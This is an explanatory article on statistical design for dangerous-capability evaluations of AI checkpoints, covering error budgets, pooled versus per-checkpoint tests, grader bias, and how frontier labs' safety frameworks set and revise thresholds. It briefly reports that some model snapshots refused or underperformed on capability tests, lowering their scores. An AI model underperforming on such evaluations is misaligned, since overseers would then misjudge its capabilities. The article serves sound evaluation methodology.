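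### Task order and shared graders

Random order matters even when evaluators try every task once. Suppose a model solves 30% of the easier half of the cyber suite and 10% of the harder half, so its overall rate is 20%. If the evaluators run the easier half first, the expected score after 200 tasks is 30%, which is above the 28.4% boundary at that look, and they raise a false alarm there about 69% of the time.

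Similarly, Hsu and Shekhar point out that when questions arrive in a natural order, a run of easy ones at the start is a poor guide to the whole bank. They also tested rules that use earlier models' records to choose the most informative next question. Random sampling was competitive with these rules on some datasets and sometimes better, and it is the easiest rule to fix in advance.

A shared grader is harder to deal with because its mistakes don't average out. Arviv and colleagues used one language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to score all the other models' answers. Suppose an automatic grader on the cyber suite passes 5% of failed attempts and never fails a real success. A model exactly at the threshold then scores 24% on average, which is the score needed for an alarm at the last look, so about half of such evaluations end in a false alarm. Adding tasks makes this worse, because it reduces random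 error but not the grader's bias. Evaluators can have people check a random sample of the grades and allow for the errors they find. They can also prefer tasks that a program can check, such as finding a hidden string.

A single problem can also affect a whole batch. Mustahsan and colleagues counted timeouts as wrong answers, which is reasonable if the aim is to reflect real use. But an overloaded server could then lower every score in one batch, and the alpha-spending calculation does not account for that.

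### Success rates near zero

For the most dangerous capabilities, a 20% threshold may be far too high, since a model that succeeds 2% of the time could already be a concern. Boundaries based on the normal approximation are unreliable at such low rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the usual normal interval has zero width when a model solves nothing, which implies certainty that its true rate is zero. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions and true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

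The test statistic in the running example avoids the first problem because its standard error uses the threshold rate instead of the observed one. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is built on the same kind of statistic. But the distribution of a small count has a longer tail on the high side, and a normal curve misses part of it.

Exact boundaries use the binomial distribution at every look. The recursion is the same as before, with a sum over counts in place of the integral. If f_k(x) is the probability of having x successes at look k without an earlier alarm, b_{k−1} is the count that triggers an alarm at the previous look, m is the number of new tasks and θ₀ is the threshold, then

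$$f_k(x) = \sum_{u < b_{k-1}} f_{k-1}(u) \binom{m}{x-u} \theta_0^{\,x-u} (1-\theta_0)^{m-x+u}$$

At each look, the evaluators choose the smallest count that keeps the total error within the amount the spending function allows so far. For a threshold of 2% and O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, the results are:

| Look | Tasks | Successes needed, normal boundary | Successes needed, exact boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
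| 1 | 100 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 12 |
| 3 | 300 | 12 | 13 |
| 4 | 400 | 14 | 15 |

The normal boundaries give a total false-alarm probability of about 3.9%, well over the intended 2.5%. The exact boundaries give only about 1.9%, because requiring one fewer success at the last look would push the total above 2.5%.

These exact boundaries assume one independent result per task. For groups of related questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that both ordinary and clustered normal intervals were too narrow in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping had the right coverage. Evaluators who want several tries per task and an exact test can reduce each task to one result, such as whether the model solved it at least once in ten tries. They then need a higher threshold than they would use for a single try.

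### One pooled test or one per slice

Evaluators can prevent easy tasks from coming first by *stratifying*, which means randomly drawing a fixed number of tasks from each slice in every batch. This also reduces the variance per task slightly, from 0.16 to 0.15 in the example with rates of 30% and 10%. Drawing more tasks from the slice with more variable results, and reweighting the score to match, would reduce it only to 0.144.

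Evaluators who use stratified sampling don't have to test each slice separately. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares two ways to estimate the overall rate with intervals that stay valid at every look: pooling all the results into a single interval, or computing an interval for each slice and averaging them. With J equal slices, the averaged interval is at least √J times as wide as the pooled one (√12 ≈ 3.5 for twelve slices), and answering the same question takes on the order of J times as many tasks.

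The penalty arises because each slice has only a share of the tasks, so its interval is wide. Averaging the widths then allows for all the slices being off in the same direction, whereas in a pooled score their errors partly cancel. Hait notes that there are sharper ways to combine slices, so the √J figure applies to this simple construction.

Hait recommends the pooled design when evaluators care about one mix of tasks they chose beforehand. Separate intervals are worth using despite the penalty when evaluators must report on each slice, or when they may want to reweight the slices later, for instance because users turn out to ask for more intrusion than exploit development. The closed tests for the cyber suite already avoid most of the penalty on F because they test F on the pooled results. The remaining penalty comes only from F's smaller share of α.

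Evaluators don't need to correct for testing two slices if they want to raise an alarm only when the model is above the threshold for every possible mix of A and B. This is true exactly when the model is above the threshold on both slices. They can therefore test each slice at the full 0.025 level and raise the alarm once both test statistics have crossed their boundaries. A false alarm would require a wrong rejection on a slice where the model is at or below the threshold, and the boundary for that slice already limits the probability of this to 0.025.

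## Do evaluations of successive checkpoints count as interim looks?

Successive checkpoints count as interim looks only if the training between them left the model's abilities unchanged. Otherwise, each checkpoint brings a new null hypothesis. In *Online control of the familywise error rate*, Tian and Ramdas (2019) distinguish sequential testing, where researchers test one hypothesis repeatedly as data accumulate, from *online* multiple testing, where hypotheses keep arriving and researchers have to decide on each one without knowing what comes next.

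Alpha-spending requires a fixed true rate. It also requires a known end, because the information fraction n/N is undefined until evaluators choose N, and a model still in training has no natural N. If evaluators plan for four checkpoints with 100 tasks each, they will have used the whole 0.025 error allowance by the fourth and have none left for a fifth.

### What a pooled score measures

Suppose evaluators ignore this and treat four checkpoints as four looks at the cyber suite, with 100 new tasks each and the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries:

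| Checkpoint | Its own score | Its own Z | Pooled score so far | Pooled score needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | −1.25 | 15.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 18% | −0.50 | 16.5% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 21% | 0.25 | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 30% | 2.50 | 21.0% | 24.0% |

The pooled score never comes near its boundary, and its final Z is only 0.5. The fourth and latest checkpoint has a Z of 2.5 on its own. It would have had to solve 43 of its 100 tasks to offset the weaker checkpoints before it and trigger a pooled alarm. If the true rates equal these scores, the pooled plan raises an alarm about 6% of the time, while a single test of the fourth checkpoint at the 0.025 level would raise one about 70% of the time.

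Pooling can also cause an alarm about the wrong checkpoint. If three successive checkpoints score 28%, 28% and 21%, the pooled score crosses its boundary at the third look (25.7% against 25.4%), although the third checkpoint barely exceeds the threshold. If the true rates were 28%, 28% and 20%, the pooled score would exceed the boundary at the third look about 47% of the time.

In closed testing terms, the pooled boundary is a valid test of the intersection hypothesis that every checkpoint so far is at or below 20%. Rejecting it means that at least one version was above the threshold, but a developer deciding whether to release the latest version needs to know about that version in particular.

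### The same tasks at every checkpoint

Evaluators often can't write 100 new tasks for every checkpoint, so they reuse the old ones. This creates correlations that √(s/t) doesn't describe. If the same tasks are hard for two checkpoints, their scores correlate at ρ, the within-task correlation, however far apart the checkpoints are in training.

With ρ = 0.5, testing four checkpoints exactly at the threshold on the same tasks, each at the 0.025 level, gives a 7.8% chance of at least one false alarm, slightly less than the 9.6% with new tasks for each checkpoint. But false alarms tend to repeat on the same tasks, because tasks that happen to be easy can raise the scores of several checkpoints. After one checkpoint raises a false alarm, another checkpoint at the threshold does so about 18% of the time on the same tasks, compared with 2.5% on new ones. A second alarm on the same tasks is therefore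 weak confirmation of the first.

Reusing the same tasks does help evaluators measure how much a model has changed. With 100 tasks and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between two checkpoints' results, reuse lowers the standard error of their difference from 5.7 points to 4.0.

### A budget for an unending series

Evaluators can keep a joint guarantee by testing each checkpoint separately and dividing α among the tests. If they know in advance that there will be four checkpoints, the Bonferroni correction gives each test a level of 0.00625 and a Z boundary of 2.498. The fourth checkpoint above just crosses that boundary with a Z of 2.5, but its exact binomial p-value of 0.011 is above 0.00625. Holm's method requires all the p-values at once, so it suits a review at the end of training better than decisions during training.

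When nobody knows how many checkpoints there will be, evaluators can use an endless series of levels with a finite total. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, one choice is

$$\alpha_j = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

which adds up to α over infinitely many tests. Foster and Stine named this kind of plan "alpha-spending" in 2008, but it divides error among hypotheses, not among looks at one hypothesis. It controls the FWER for any dependence between the p-values, as *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) notes, so it remains valid when evaluators reuse tasks, provided each p-value is correct on its own.

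With α = 0.025 and 400 new tasks per checkpoint, the levels work out as follows:

| Checkpoint | Level | Z needed | Score needed | Chance of an alarm if the true rate is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 2.16 | 24.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 2.67 | 25.3% | 44% |
| 4 | 0.00095 | 3.11 | 26.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.00015 | 3.61 | 27.2% | 15% |

A Bonferroni correction for ten checkpoints would test each one at a level of 0.0025, with a 39% chance of an alarm at each. This is better from the third checkpoint onward, but it allows no eleventh test. In *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials*, Yao, Robertson and Jaki (2026) mention a series that falls more slowly, in proportion to j^−1.6. It would start at 0.011 and still allow 0.00027 at the tenth test.

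The levels in any such series eventually become so strict that the tests can reject almost nothing, which *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) calls "alpha-death". This is especially bad for capability testing because the levels are least strict for early checkpoints, which are usually the least capable. Evaluators can choose other weights beforehand, for example by reserving half of α for release candidates. They can also start again with a total α of 0.025 for each released model, but then the guarantee covers only one release at a time. Over ten independent releases, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 22%.

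### Saving error on the early checkpoints

Tian and Ramdas's online fallback procedure aims to waste less of the budget by passing the level of a rejected hypothesis on to later ones, and it works under any dependence among the tests. In their simulations, it helped noticeably when real effects came at the start but barely improved on the plain series when they were scattered at random. A capable model's true alarms come late, so this recycling could make later alarms easier to raise, but not the first.

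Their other method, ADDIS-Spending, fits checkpoints better. The evaluators choose two cutoffs for the p-value, say 0.25 and 0.5, and a checkpoint uses up a term of the series only if its p-value falls between them. For a model exactly at the threshold, this happens a quarter of the time, so the method multiplies every level by 0.25 to compensate for the tests that use up no term.

A score below 20% gives a p-value above 0.5. If nine early checkpoints all score below 20%, the tenth is still tested at the first term of the series, a level of 0.0038, whereas the plain series would allow 0.00015. The tradeoff is that the level at the first checkpoint falls from 0.015 to 0.0038. The basic method also requires independent p-values, so each checkpoint needs new tasks. Tian and Ramdas offer a version that allows dependence between neighbouring tests, but a permanent task set makes all the tests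 dependent.

Each checkpoint can have its own interim looks. The closest medical parallel is a *platform trial*, in which new treatments join at any time and researchers analyse each one repeatedly. Yao and colleagues extended ADDIS-Spending to these trials by giving each treatment a level from the series and a group sequential boundary at that level. A treatment counts as having used a term until researchers reach a decision on it, after which the levels of later treatments can rise. Their proof requires independence, which in theory fails when treatments share a control group, much as it would when checkpoints share tasks.

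The two are simpler to combine with the plain series. Evaluators can treat the fourth checkpoint's 0.00095 as its total α and divide it among looks and slices with the methods for a single model.

### If capability only rises

If further training never lowers the true rate, an alarm on one checkpoint applies to every later checkpoint without another test. If that alarm was false, the alarms carried forward to later checkpoints may be false too, but the probability of at least one false alarm doesn't change.

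The pooled boundary now also limits false alarms about the latest checkpoint as intended, because the average of all the rates so far can't be higher than the latest rate. It still misses sudden gains, but evaluators can reduce this problem by pooling only the last two checkpoints, if they decide to do so beforehand. With 100 tasks each, scores of 26% and 27% give separate Z values of 1.50 and 1.75, both below the alarm threshold of 1.96, while pooling them gives 2.30, which is above it.

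Fischer and colleagues describe an online version of fixed-sequence testing, which could be applied to checkpoints in order of training. In the example, it would stop at the first checkpoint, with its 15%, and never raise an alarm. Evaluators can instead run the test backward once training ends. They would then raise an alarm on the fourth checkpoint, fail to reject at the third and stop. The backward test is valid even if capability sometimes falls, but evaluators can't use it to get warnings during training.

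Measured capability may fall from one checkpoint to the next, most obviously because of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The model may then score lower on tasks it could still do. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version, without the training that produces refusals, but that version is a different model with its own true rate.

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several automated biology test scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because refusals tended to lower the scores on some of these tests. Even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed.

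Scores can also fall from one release to the next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model scored 0.47 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, while its predecessor Opus 4.7 scored 0.50. On an RNA task, Opus 4.8 predicted the function of sequences better than every earlier model tested but designed worse sequences than Opus 4.6. Chance might explain the small virology gap, but the RNA results suggest that abilities within one domain don't all improve together.

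The test can also change. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, but for a model near a threshold, a shift of that size could be mistaken for a gain or loss from training.

### Which snapshot's score do developers report?

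Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes unusually clearly how the company handles successive checkpoints, which it calls snapshots. Anthropic tested several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. Some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, and others on cyber or autonomy tests. The company included every snapshot's scores in its capability assessment.

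Most results in the card are for the final model, but many of the dangerous-capability results are for whichever snapshot scored highest. For the automated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, Anthropic reports the highest score from any snapshot on each evaluation to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. These scores may come from different snapshots, because one can score highest on virology and another on sequence design.

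The highest of several noisy scores is also too high on average. Suppose five snapshots have exactly the same ability and evaluators measure each independently with a standard error of 2 points, as on 400 tasks at a 20% success rate. The expected maximum of five standard normal variables is 1.163, so the best score overstates the true rate by

$$1.163 \times 2 \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

on average. With two snapshots the excess is 1.1 points, and with ten it is 3.1. If all five snapshots share the same tasks and ρ = 0.5, it falls to about 1.6 points, because part of the luck is common to all of them. It nearly disappears when one snapshot is clearly the best: if one is really 4 points better than the other four, the highest score overstates its ability by only about 0.3 points.

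If all five snapshots are exactly at the threshold, the best of their independent scores averages 22.3% and passes the uncorrected boundary of 23.9% about 12% of the time. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 0.025, evaluators who raise an alarm on the best score need a boundary of 25.2%. They could also use these results to choose the best snapshot and then test it on new tasks at the 0.025 level, which removes the selection bias.

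For Anthropic, the bias is mostly toward caution, because most of its evaluations are "rule-out" tests, meant to show that a model is below a threshold, and using the highest score makes it harder to clear a model. Crossing a rule-out level doesn't automatically raise an alarm, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide based on all the evidence. A score difference of a couple of points would probably have mattered little in Opus 4.6's most demanding biology assessment, because the model had largely saturated the automated tests and the company relied mainly on trials with people and expert red-teaming.

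The cards for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 report results from the final snapshot by default. Anthropic says its final determination also draws on trends during training. Fitting a trend can use the earlier checkpoints without treating them as the same model. A straight line fitted to scores of 15%, 18%, 21% and 30% gives an estimate of 28.2% for the fourth checkpoint, with a standard error of about 3.3 points, compared with 4 for the fourth score alone. The resulting Z is 2.45, close to the 2.5 from that score alone. The fitted line is somewhat more precise if progress is steady, but it would understate a sudden jump.

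### How late does an alarm come?

Stricter boundaries also delay the discovery of a real capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, gave an early mathematical treatment of this cost. They place dangers on a single scale of severity y and estimate a model's level as the highest one that any test detects, ŷ. The function r(u) describes how sensitive the available tests are at severity u. If the model's real level is y_t, the chance of detecting that it has reached a threshold y* is

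$$P(\hat y \ge y^*) = 1 - \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If r is 0.5 everywhere, a model one unit past the threshold has a 39% chance of being detected, and the chance reaches 90% at 4.6 units. If no test covers the first two units above the threshold, r is zero there, and the model can't be detected until it has passed them. Using this mathematical model, Bova and colleagues find that gaps in testing increase both the lag and the downward bias of the estimate. They recommend investing in both tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers, so that a jump in capability can't go unnoticed for long.

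Their estimate is a maximum, like Anthropic's highest score, but it is biased downward. They assume that a model fails every test above its real level, so chance can only make it look less capable. The calculation for five snapshots instead assumes that elicitation is complete and that the only error is random noise around the true rate. A real campaign has both kinds of error, so when elicitation is poor, even the highest score from many snapshots may understate what the model can do.

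The error budget adds a lag of its own. Suppose a model's true rate starts at 16% and rises by two points per checkpoint, so that the fourth, at 22%, is the first one above the threshold. The evaluators run 400 new tasks on each:

| Alarm raised by | Every checkpoint tested at 0.025 | Levels from 6α/(π²j²) |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 4 (22%) | 18% | 2% |
| Checkpoint 5 (24%) | 60% | 14% |
| Checkpoint 6 (26%) | 93% | 47% |
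| Checkpoint 7 (28%) | over 99% | 84% |

The budget delays the alarm by about one and a quarter checkpoints on average. It prevents few false alarms, because uncorrected tests have only about a 2.6% chance of raising one before the model crosses the threshold, nearly all of it from the checkpoint at exactly 20%. The budget helps more when progress stalls near the threshold. With ten checkpoints all at 20%, uncorrected tests would raise at least one false alarm 22% of the time, compared with 2.3% under the budget. Evaluators rarely know in advance which of these paths a model will follow, and a company's rules on when to re-evaluate affect how many checkpoints they test. Change-detection methods, which detect when a rate shifts, aim to minimise the delay itself.

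## Are thresholds, slices and looks fixed before the results are seen?

A company's rules on re-evaluation decide how many checkpoints it tests, and the error guarantees described so far hold only if evaluators settle such rules before they see any scores. For the cyber suite, a complete plan would fix six things:

| What to fix | Choice for the cyber suite | A later change that could create an alarm |
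|---|---|---|
| Family | A, B and F on one checkpoint | Leaving B out of the correction after a low score |
| Threshold | 20% | Lowering it to 19% |
| Spending function | O'Brien-Fleming-type, 0.025 over 400 tasks | Adding tasks after a near miss |
| Elicitation | One prompt, one set of tools, one try per task | Rewriting the prompt until the score rises |
| Grading | A task counts only if the model finds a hidden string | Giving credit for partial solutions |
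| Exclusions | Tasks that fail a check before the run | Removing faulty tasks found among the failures |

Task exclusions are easy to overlook. Suppose a model solves 95 of the 400 tasks, which gives a Z of 1.88 and no alarm. The evaluators then inspect the failures and find ten tasks that no model could have solved because of a misconfigured server. Removing them leaves 95 of 390 solved and raises Z to 2.15, above the last boundary of 2.01. Removing impossible tasks is reasonable, but evaluators who inspect only the failures will miss faults that raised the score, such as a visible string that should have been hidden. They can avoid this by checking every task before the run, or by inspecting the successes just as closely.

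### Google's rules

Google runs its risk assessments "as appropriate" on various checkpoints or versions of a model, before and after release. It does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it examines checkpoints that have finished a round of post-training, the stage after initial training that shapes a model's behaviour and skills. It uses the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may add light versions of its dangerous-capability tests. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable.

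Earlier results therefore determine which checkpoints get a full test, but this screening doesn't inflate the false-alarm rate. If a screen can only cancel a full test and can't raise an alarm itself, each checkpoint's chance of a false alarm stays within the full test's significance level. Screening can miss dangerous capabilities, though, because a checkpoint with ordinary benchmark scores may have gained one dangerous skill.

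Google may also test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress is so fast that its safety buffer no longer seems adequate. If the extra tests are further looks at the same model, earlier results have influenced their timing, which alpha-spending doesn't allow. If they cover new checkpoints, each checkpoint adds a hypothesis to the family. Under the framework's first version, from May 2024, Google aimed to test at fixed intervals, after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of training methods) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Evaluators could have assigned each round its share of α in advance.

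When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level. If the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from that level, its response may include updating the threshold. This rule seems intended for cases like Gemini 3 Pro, which set off an alert and then solved none of the 13 harder challenges.

Evaluators can move a numerical threshold on one suite after seeing the score without invalidating the test's error bound, although doing so sounds like a serious breach of the plan. Suppose a model scores 23% on all 400 tasks. The one-sided 97.5% lower confidence limit for its true rate is 19.1%, so the test would reject every threshold below 19.1% and none above it. If the evaluators then lower the threshold from 20% to 19% and raise an alarm, they are claiming that the true rate is above 19%. That claim can be false only if the true rate is below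 the confidence limit, which happens at most 2.5% of the time, whichever threshold they pick. With several looks, the repeated confidence interval has the same property.

For the same reason, a second threshold on the same suite needs no correction. Google has added lower "tracked capability levels" in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to a later update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Evaluators could compare one confidence limit with both the tracked level and the higher one.

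The developer chose 20% because it considered models above that level dangerous, and a threshold that changes with the scores no longer marks that level. Raising the threshold after an alarm can't cause a false alarm, but a company that did so every time would never have to act on an alarm. Google allows the change only if the model is far from the critical level, which gives some protection, but Google itself judges whether that condition is met. Its alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments as well as test results, and nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate for an expert's opinion as they can for a sample of tasks.

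### Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules

Anthropic also used to have a fixed schedule. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its policy's version history that one round of evaluations in 2024 finished three days after its three-month deadline because staff were refining the elicitation. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In the same round, it also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with tasks it considered a stronger test.

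Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must produce an extra analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The triggers for this extra analysis depend on what Anthropic has already learned about the model. The company says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

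Anthropic defines its thresholds in words, although some contain numbers. A model passes the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. No benchmark score is enough to determine whether either condition is met. Anthropic clarified the second condition in April 2026 and revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the thresholds in both domains as updated since the previous report.

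In November, Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which the company based this determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. Such an alarm may well be right, but it has no false-alarm rate in the statistical sense because it didn't come from a sample of task results.

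People can also disagree about whether the same evidence meets a threshold defined in words. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to a statistical plan. The company sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated evaluations in advance. These are levels of performance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal safety group then reviews the results with all the other evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to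 release, and also smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable, so some of its tests depend on earlier results too.

The evaluation rules in these three frameworks set no allowed probability of a false alarm. OpenAI aims for evaluations with "high precision and high recall" but gives no target for either. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of models above the threshold that trigger an alarm. Setting a pass mark in advance doesn't determine precision or recall. If evaluators raised an alarm at scores of 20% or more on the 400 cyber tasks, a model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would trigger one about half the time, and a model at 18% would trigger one about 15% of the time.

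OpenAI assessed Astra in stages. It first announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra neared that level. After additional evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached the Critical level. The definition of Critical in the first announcement closely matches the wording of April 2025, so OpenAI had fixed the threshold, at least in words, well before the results. But the early results influenced how much further testing the model received. An error guarantee would require the additional evaluations to be either a separate test on new tasks or part of a plan that had not yet used up its allowed error.

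Such evaluations are also a key part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as McCaslin and colleagues note. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit that code and a California law, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

Evaluators also make unplanned choices when a test becomes too easy. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore committed to a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. If evaluators write a harder suite instead, the old threshold of 20% doesn't apply to it, and they have to choose a new one. The choice can decide the verdict, as Gemini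 3 Pro's opposite results on Google's older and newer challenges show. Evaluators could fix the next suite, its threshold, and the old-suite score that triggers the switch in advance.

### One p-value, three verdicts

The choice of family, the set of tests corrected together, can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same data. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. They moved an instruction about the answer's format from the user's objection to the original question. On the 36 questions that two small models both answered correctly at first, this raised the rate at which one model gave in by 19 percentage points and lowered the other's by 8. The p-value for the difference between the two models was 0.0059.

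They applied Holm's method, with a total level of 0.05, to three different families. A second result, about whether the objection came before or after one model's answer, was in two of them:

| Family | Number of tests | Format instruction, p = 0.0059 | Timing of the objection, p = 0.0162 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hypotheses | 6 | Passes (cutoff 0.0167) | Passes (cutoff 0.025) |
| Format experiment only | 13 | Fails (cutoff 0.0042) | Not in this family |
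| All comparisons in the paper | 41 | Fails (cutoff 0.0021) | Fails (cutoff 0.0023) |

The tables in Gupta and colleagues' paper show that the grouping changes the verdict on two results, though the text reports one. The margins are also thin. If the smallest family had contained two more tests with unimpressive results, the timing result would have failed, and with six more, the format result would have too.

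They prefer the smallest family because they think the largest one penalizes a hypothesis for being replicated and gives control checks the same weight as the main claims. These are good reasons, and readers who disagree can use the other two versions, which are also published. But the reasons were given alongside the results, so readers can't rule out that the results influenced the choice. The choice of questions also mattered. For the model that gave in more often, the effect of moving the instruction had a p-value of 0.046 on the 36 shared questions and 0.085 on all 42 that it had answered correctly.

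The alarm on slice A in the cyber suite is just as fragile. Its p-value of 0.0023 is below Holm's first cutoff of 0.0083 when the family is A, B and F. If the evaluators had tested nine more slices and counted them in the family, the first cutoff would have been 0.0021 and there would have been no alarm.

### Changing the elicitation until the score rises

Evaluators rarely get a model's best performance on the first attempt. They rewrite the prompt, add tools or allow more computing time, and run the tasks again. Each new setup that could lead to an alarm is another test, so a report that describes only the final setup undercounts the tests.

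Suppose a model's true rate is 20% whatever the prompt, and the evaluators run 400 tasks with each prompt until a score passes the uncorrected boundary of 23.9%. If they reuse the same tasks and the within-task correlation is 0.5, the chance of a false alarm grows like this:

| Prompts they are willing to try | Same 400 tasks each time | 400 new tasks each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
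| 5 | 9% | 12% |
| 10 | 14% | 22% |
| 20 | 21% | 40% |

Reusing the tasks looks safer here only because the calculation assumes that no prompt helps. In practice, evaluators who study the failures and adjust the prompt to fix them can raise the score on those tasks without raising it on others of the same kind.

A better prompt can also bring out an ability the model already had, in which case the alarm is correct. The null hypothesis should therefore be that the true rate is at or below 20% with every prompt the evaluators try. A Bonferroni correction for the number of prompts gives one valid test. With ten prompts, each must score 25.6% to raise the alarm, and a prompt that brings out a true rate of 25% has about a 39% chance of reaching that score.

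Evaluators can often do better by developing the prompt on 100 tasks and then testing the best version once on the other 300. That test needs a score of 24.5%, and its power is about 58% if the true rate with the chosen prompt is 25%. Evaluators don't have to count the discarded prompts, because they didn't use those 300 results to choose the prompt. The method works less well if 100 tasks are too few to tell a good prompt from one that scored well by chance.

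Neither method covers techniques that don't exist yet. OpenAI treats each round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve. This is sensible, but it means the number of setups has no natural limit. Some techniques also change what the threshold means. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces several answers and the best one counts. A 20% threshold set for single answers would be too low if the best of ten answers counted.

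### The case for flexibility

Developers have good reasons not to commit fully to a plan in advance. A suite written a year ago may omit today's most worrying attack, and a strict timetable can produce worse tests, as Anthropic found when its deadline conflicted with better elicitation. On the cyber suite, a prompt that raises a model's true rate from 22% to 25% increases the power of a single test from 18% to 69%. If a rigid plan caused evaluators to miss that prompt, the loss of power would far outweigh the benefit of an exact false-alarm rate.

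The frameworks also don't base decisions on scores alone. Google acknowledges that its assessments are often partly subjective, and OpenAI's safety group considers how sound each evaluation was. Anthropic argues that requiring a strong overall case for safety leaves room for better methods, though it concedes that companies may differ widely on what counts as a good assessment. A committee that knows the likely causes of a false alarm can set it aside, which isn't possible with a boundary alone.

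This is a fair defence of using judgment, but evaluators still need to count their tests. People who see the best score from ten prompts, without hearing about the other nine, will overrate the evidence however carefully they weigh it. They need to know how many prompts, slices and checkpoints the evaluators tried, even if nobody applies a formal correction.

### Partial remedies

A registered plan records the six choices with a date before testing starts, and it can include rules for later changes. Such a plan could include Google's option to test more often when progress is fast, if each new checkpoint were tested on new tasks at the next level in an endless series. Evaluators could then add a test at any time, because each level limits the false alarms of its own test regardless of earlier results. Some statistical methods need no fixed schedule, even for repeated looks at one model.

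Evaluators can also explore freely and then confirm. Suppose they try many prompts on twelve slices with no correction, and one slice looks dangerous. They fix the prompt, draw 200 new tasks from that slice and test once at the 0.025 level. The chance that this test confirms a false alarm is at most 2.5%, however they searched. The test confirms the alarm about 92% of the time if the true rate on the slice is 30%, but only 43% of the time if it is 25%. A failed confirmation is therefore a poor reason to drop all precautions. OpenAI's framework already provides for safeguard work to begin when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision.

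Evaluators can get the new tasks by holding back a confirmatory set that nobody uses for training or prompt development. Repeated use makes the set less useful for confirmation, because an easy set can produce the same false alarm on one checkpoint after another. Dividing 400 protected tasks into four sets would allow four separate confirmations, but each would have only about 26% power at a true rate of 25%. Evaluators who expect many exploratory alarms therefore need a way to keep producing tasks.

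Reporting standards make departures from a plan easier to see. Under STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed in consultation with 23 experts, developers should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. They should also name the exact model versions, describe the elicitation, and report the uncertainty and the number of runs. In addition, they should state what evidence would falsify the report's conclusions and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. Its summary checklist has no item for the number of tests in the family or for corrections to the error rate, so a developer could meet the standard and still leave readers unable to tell how many chances there were for an alarm.

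Publishing a full plan for a biological or cyber test could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give any sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the public report. A developer could deposit its evaluation plan in the same way before testing, and the institute could later confirm which choices came before the results.

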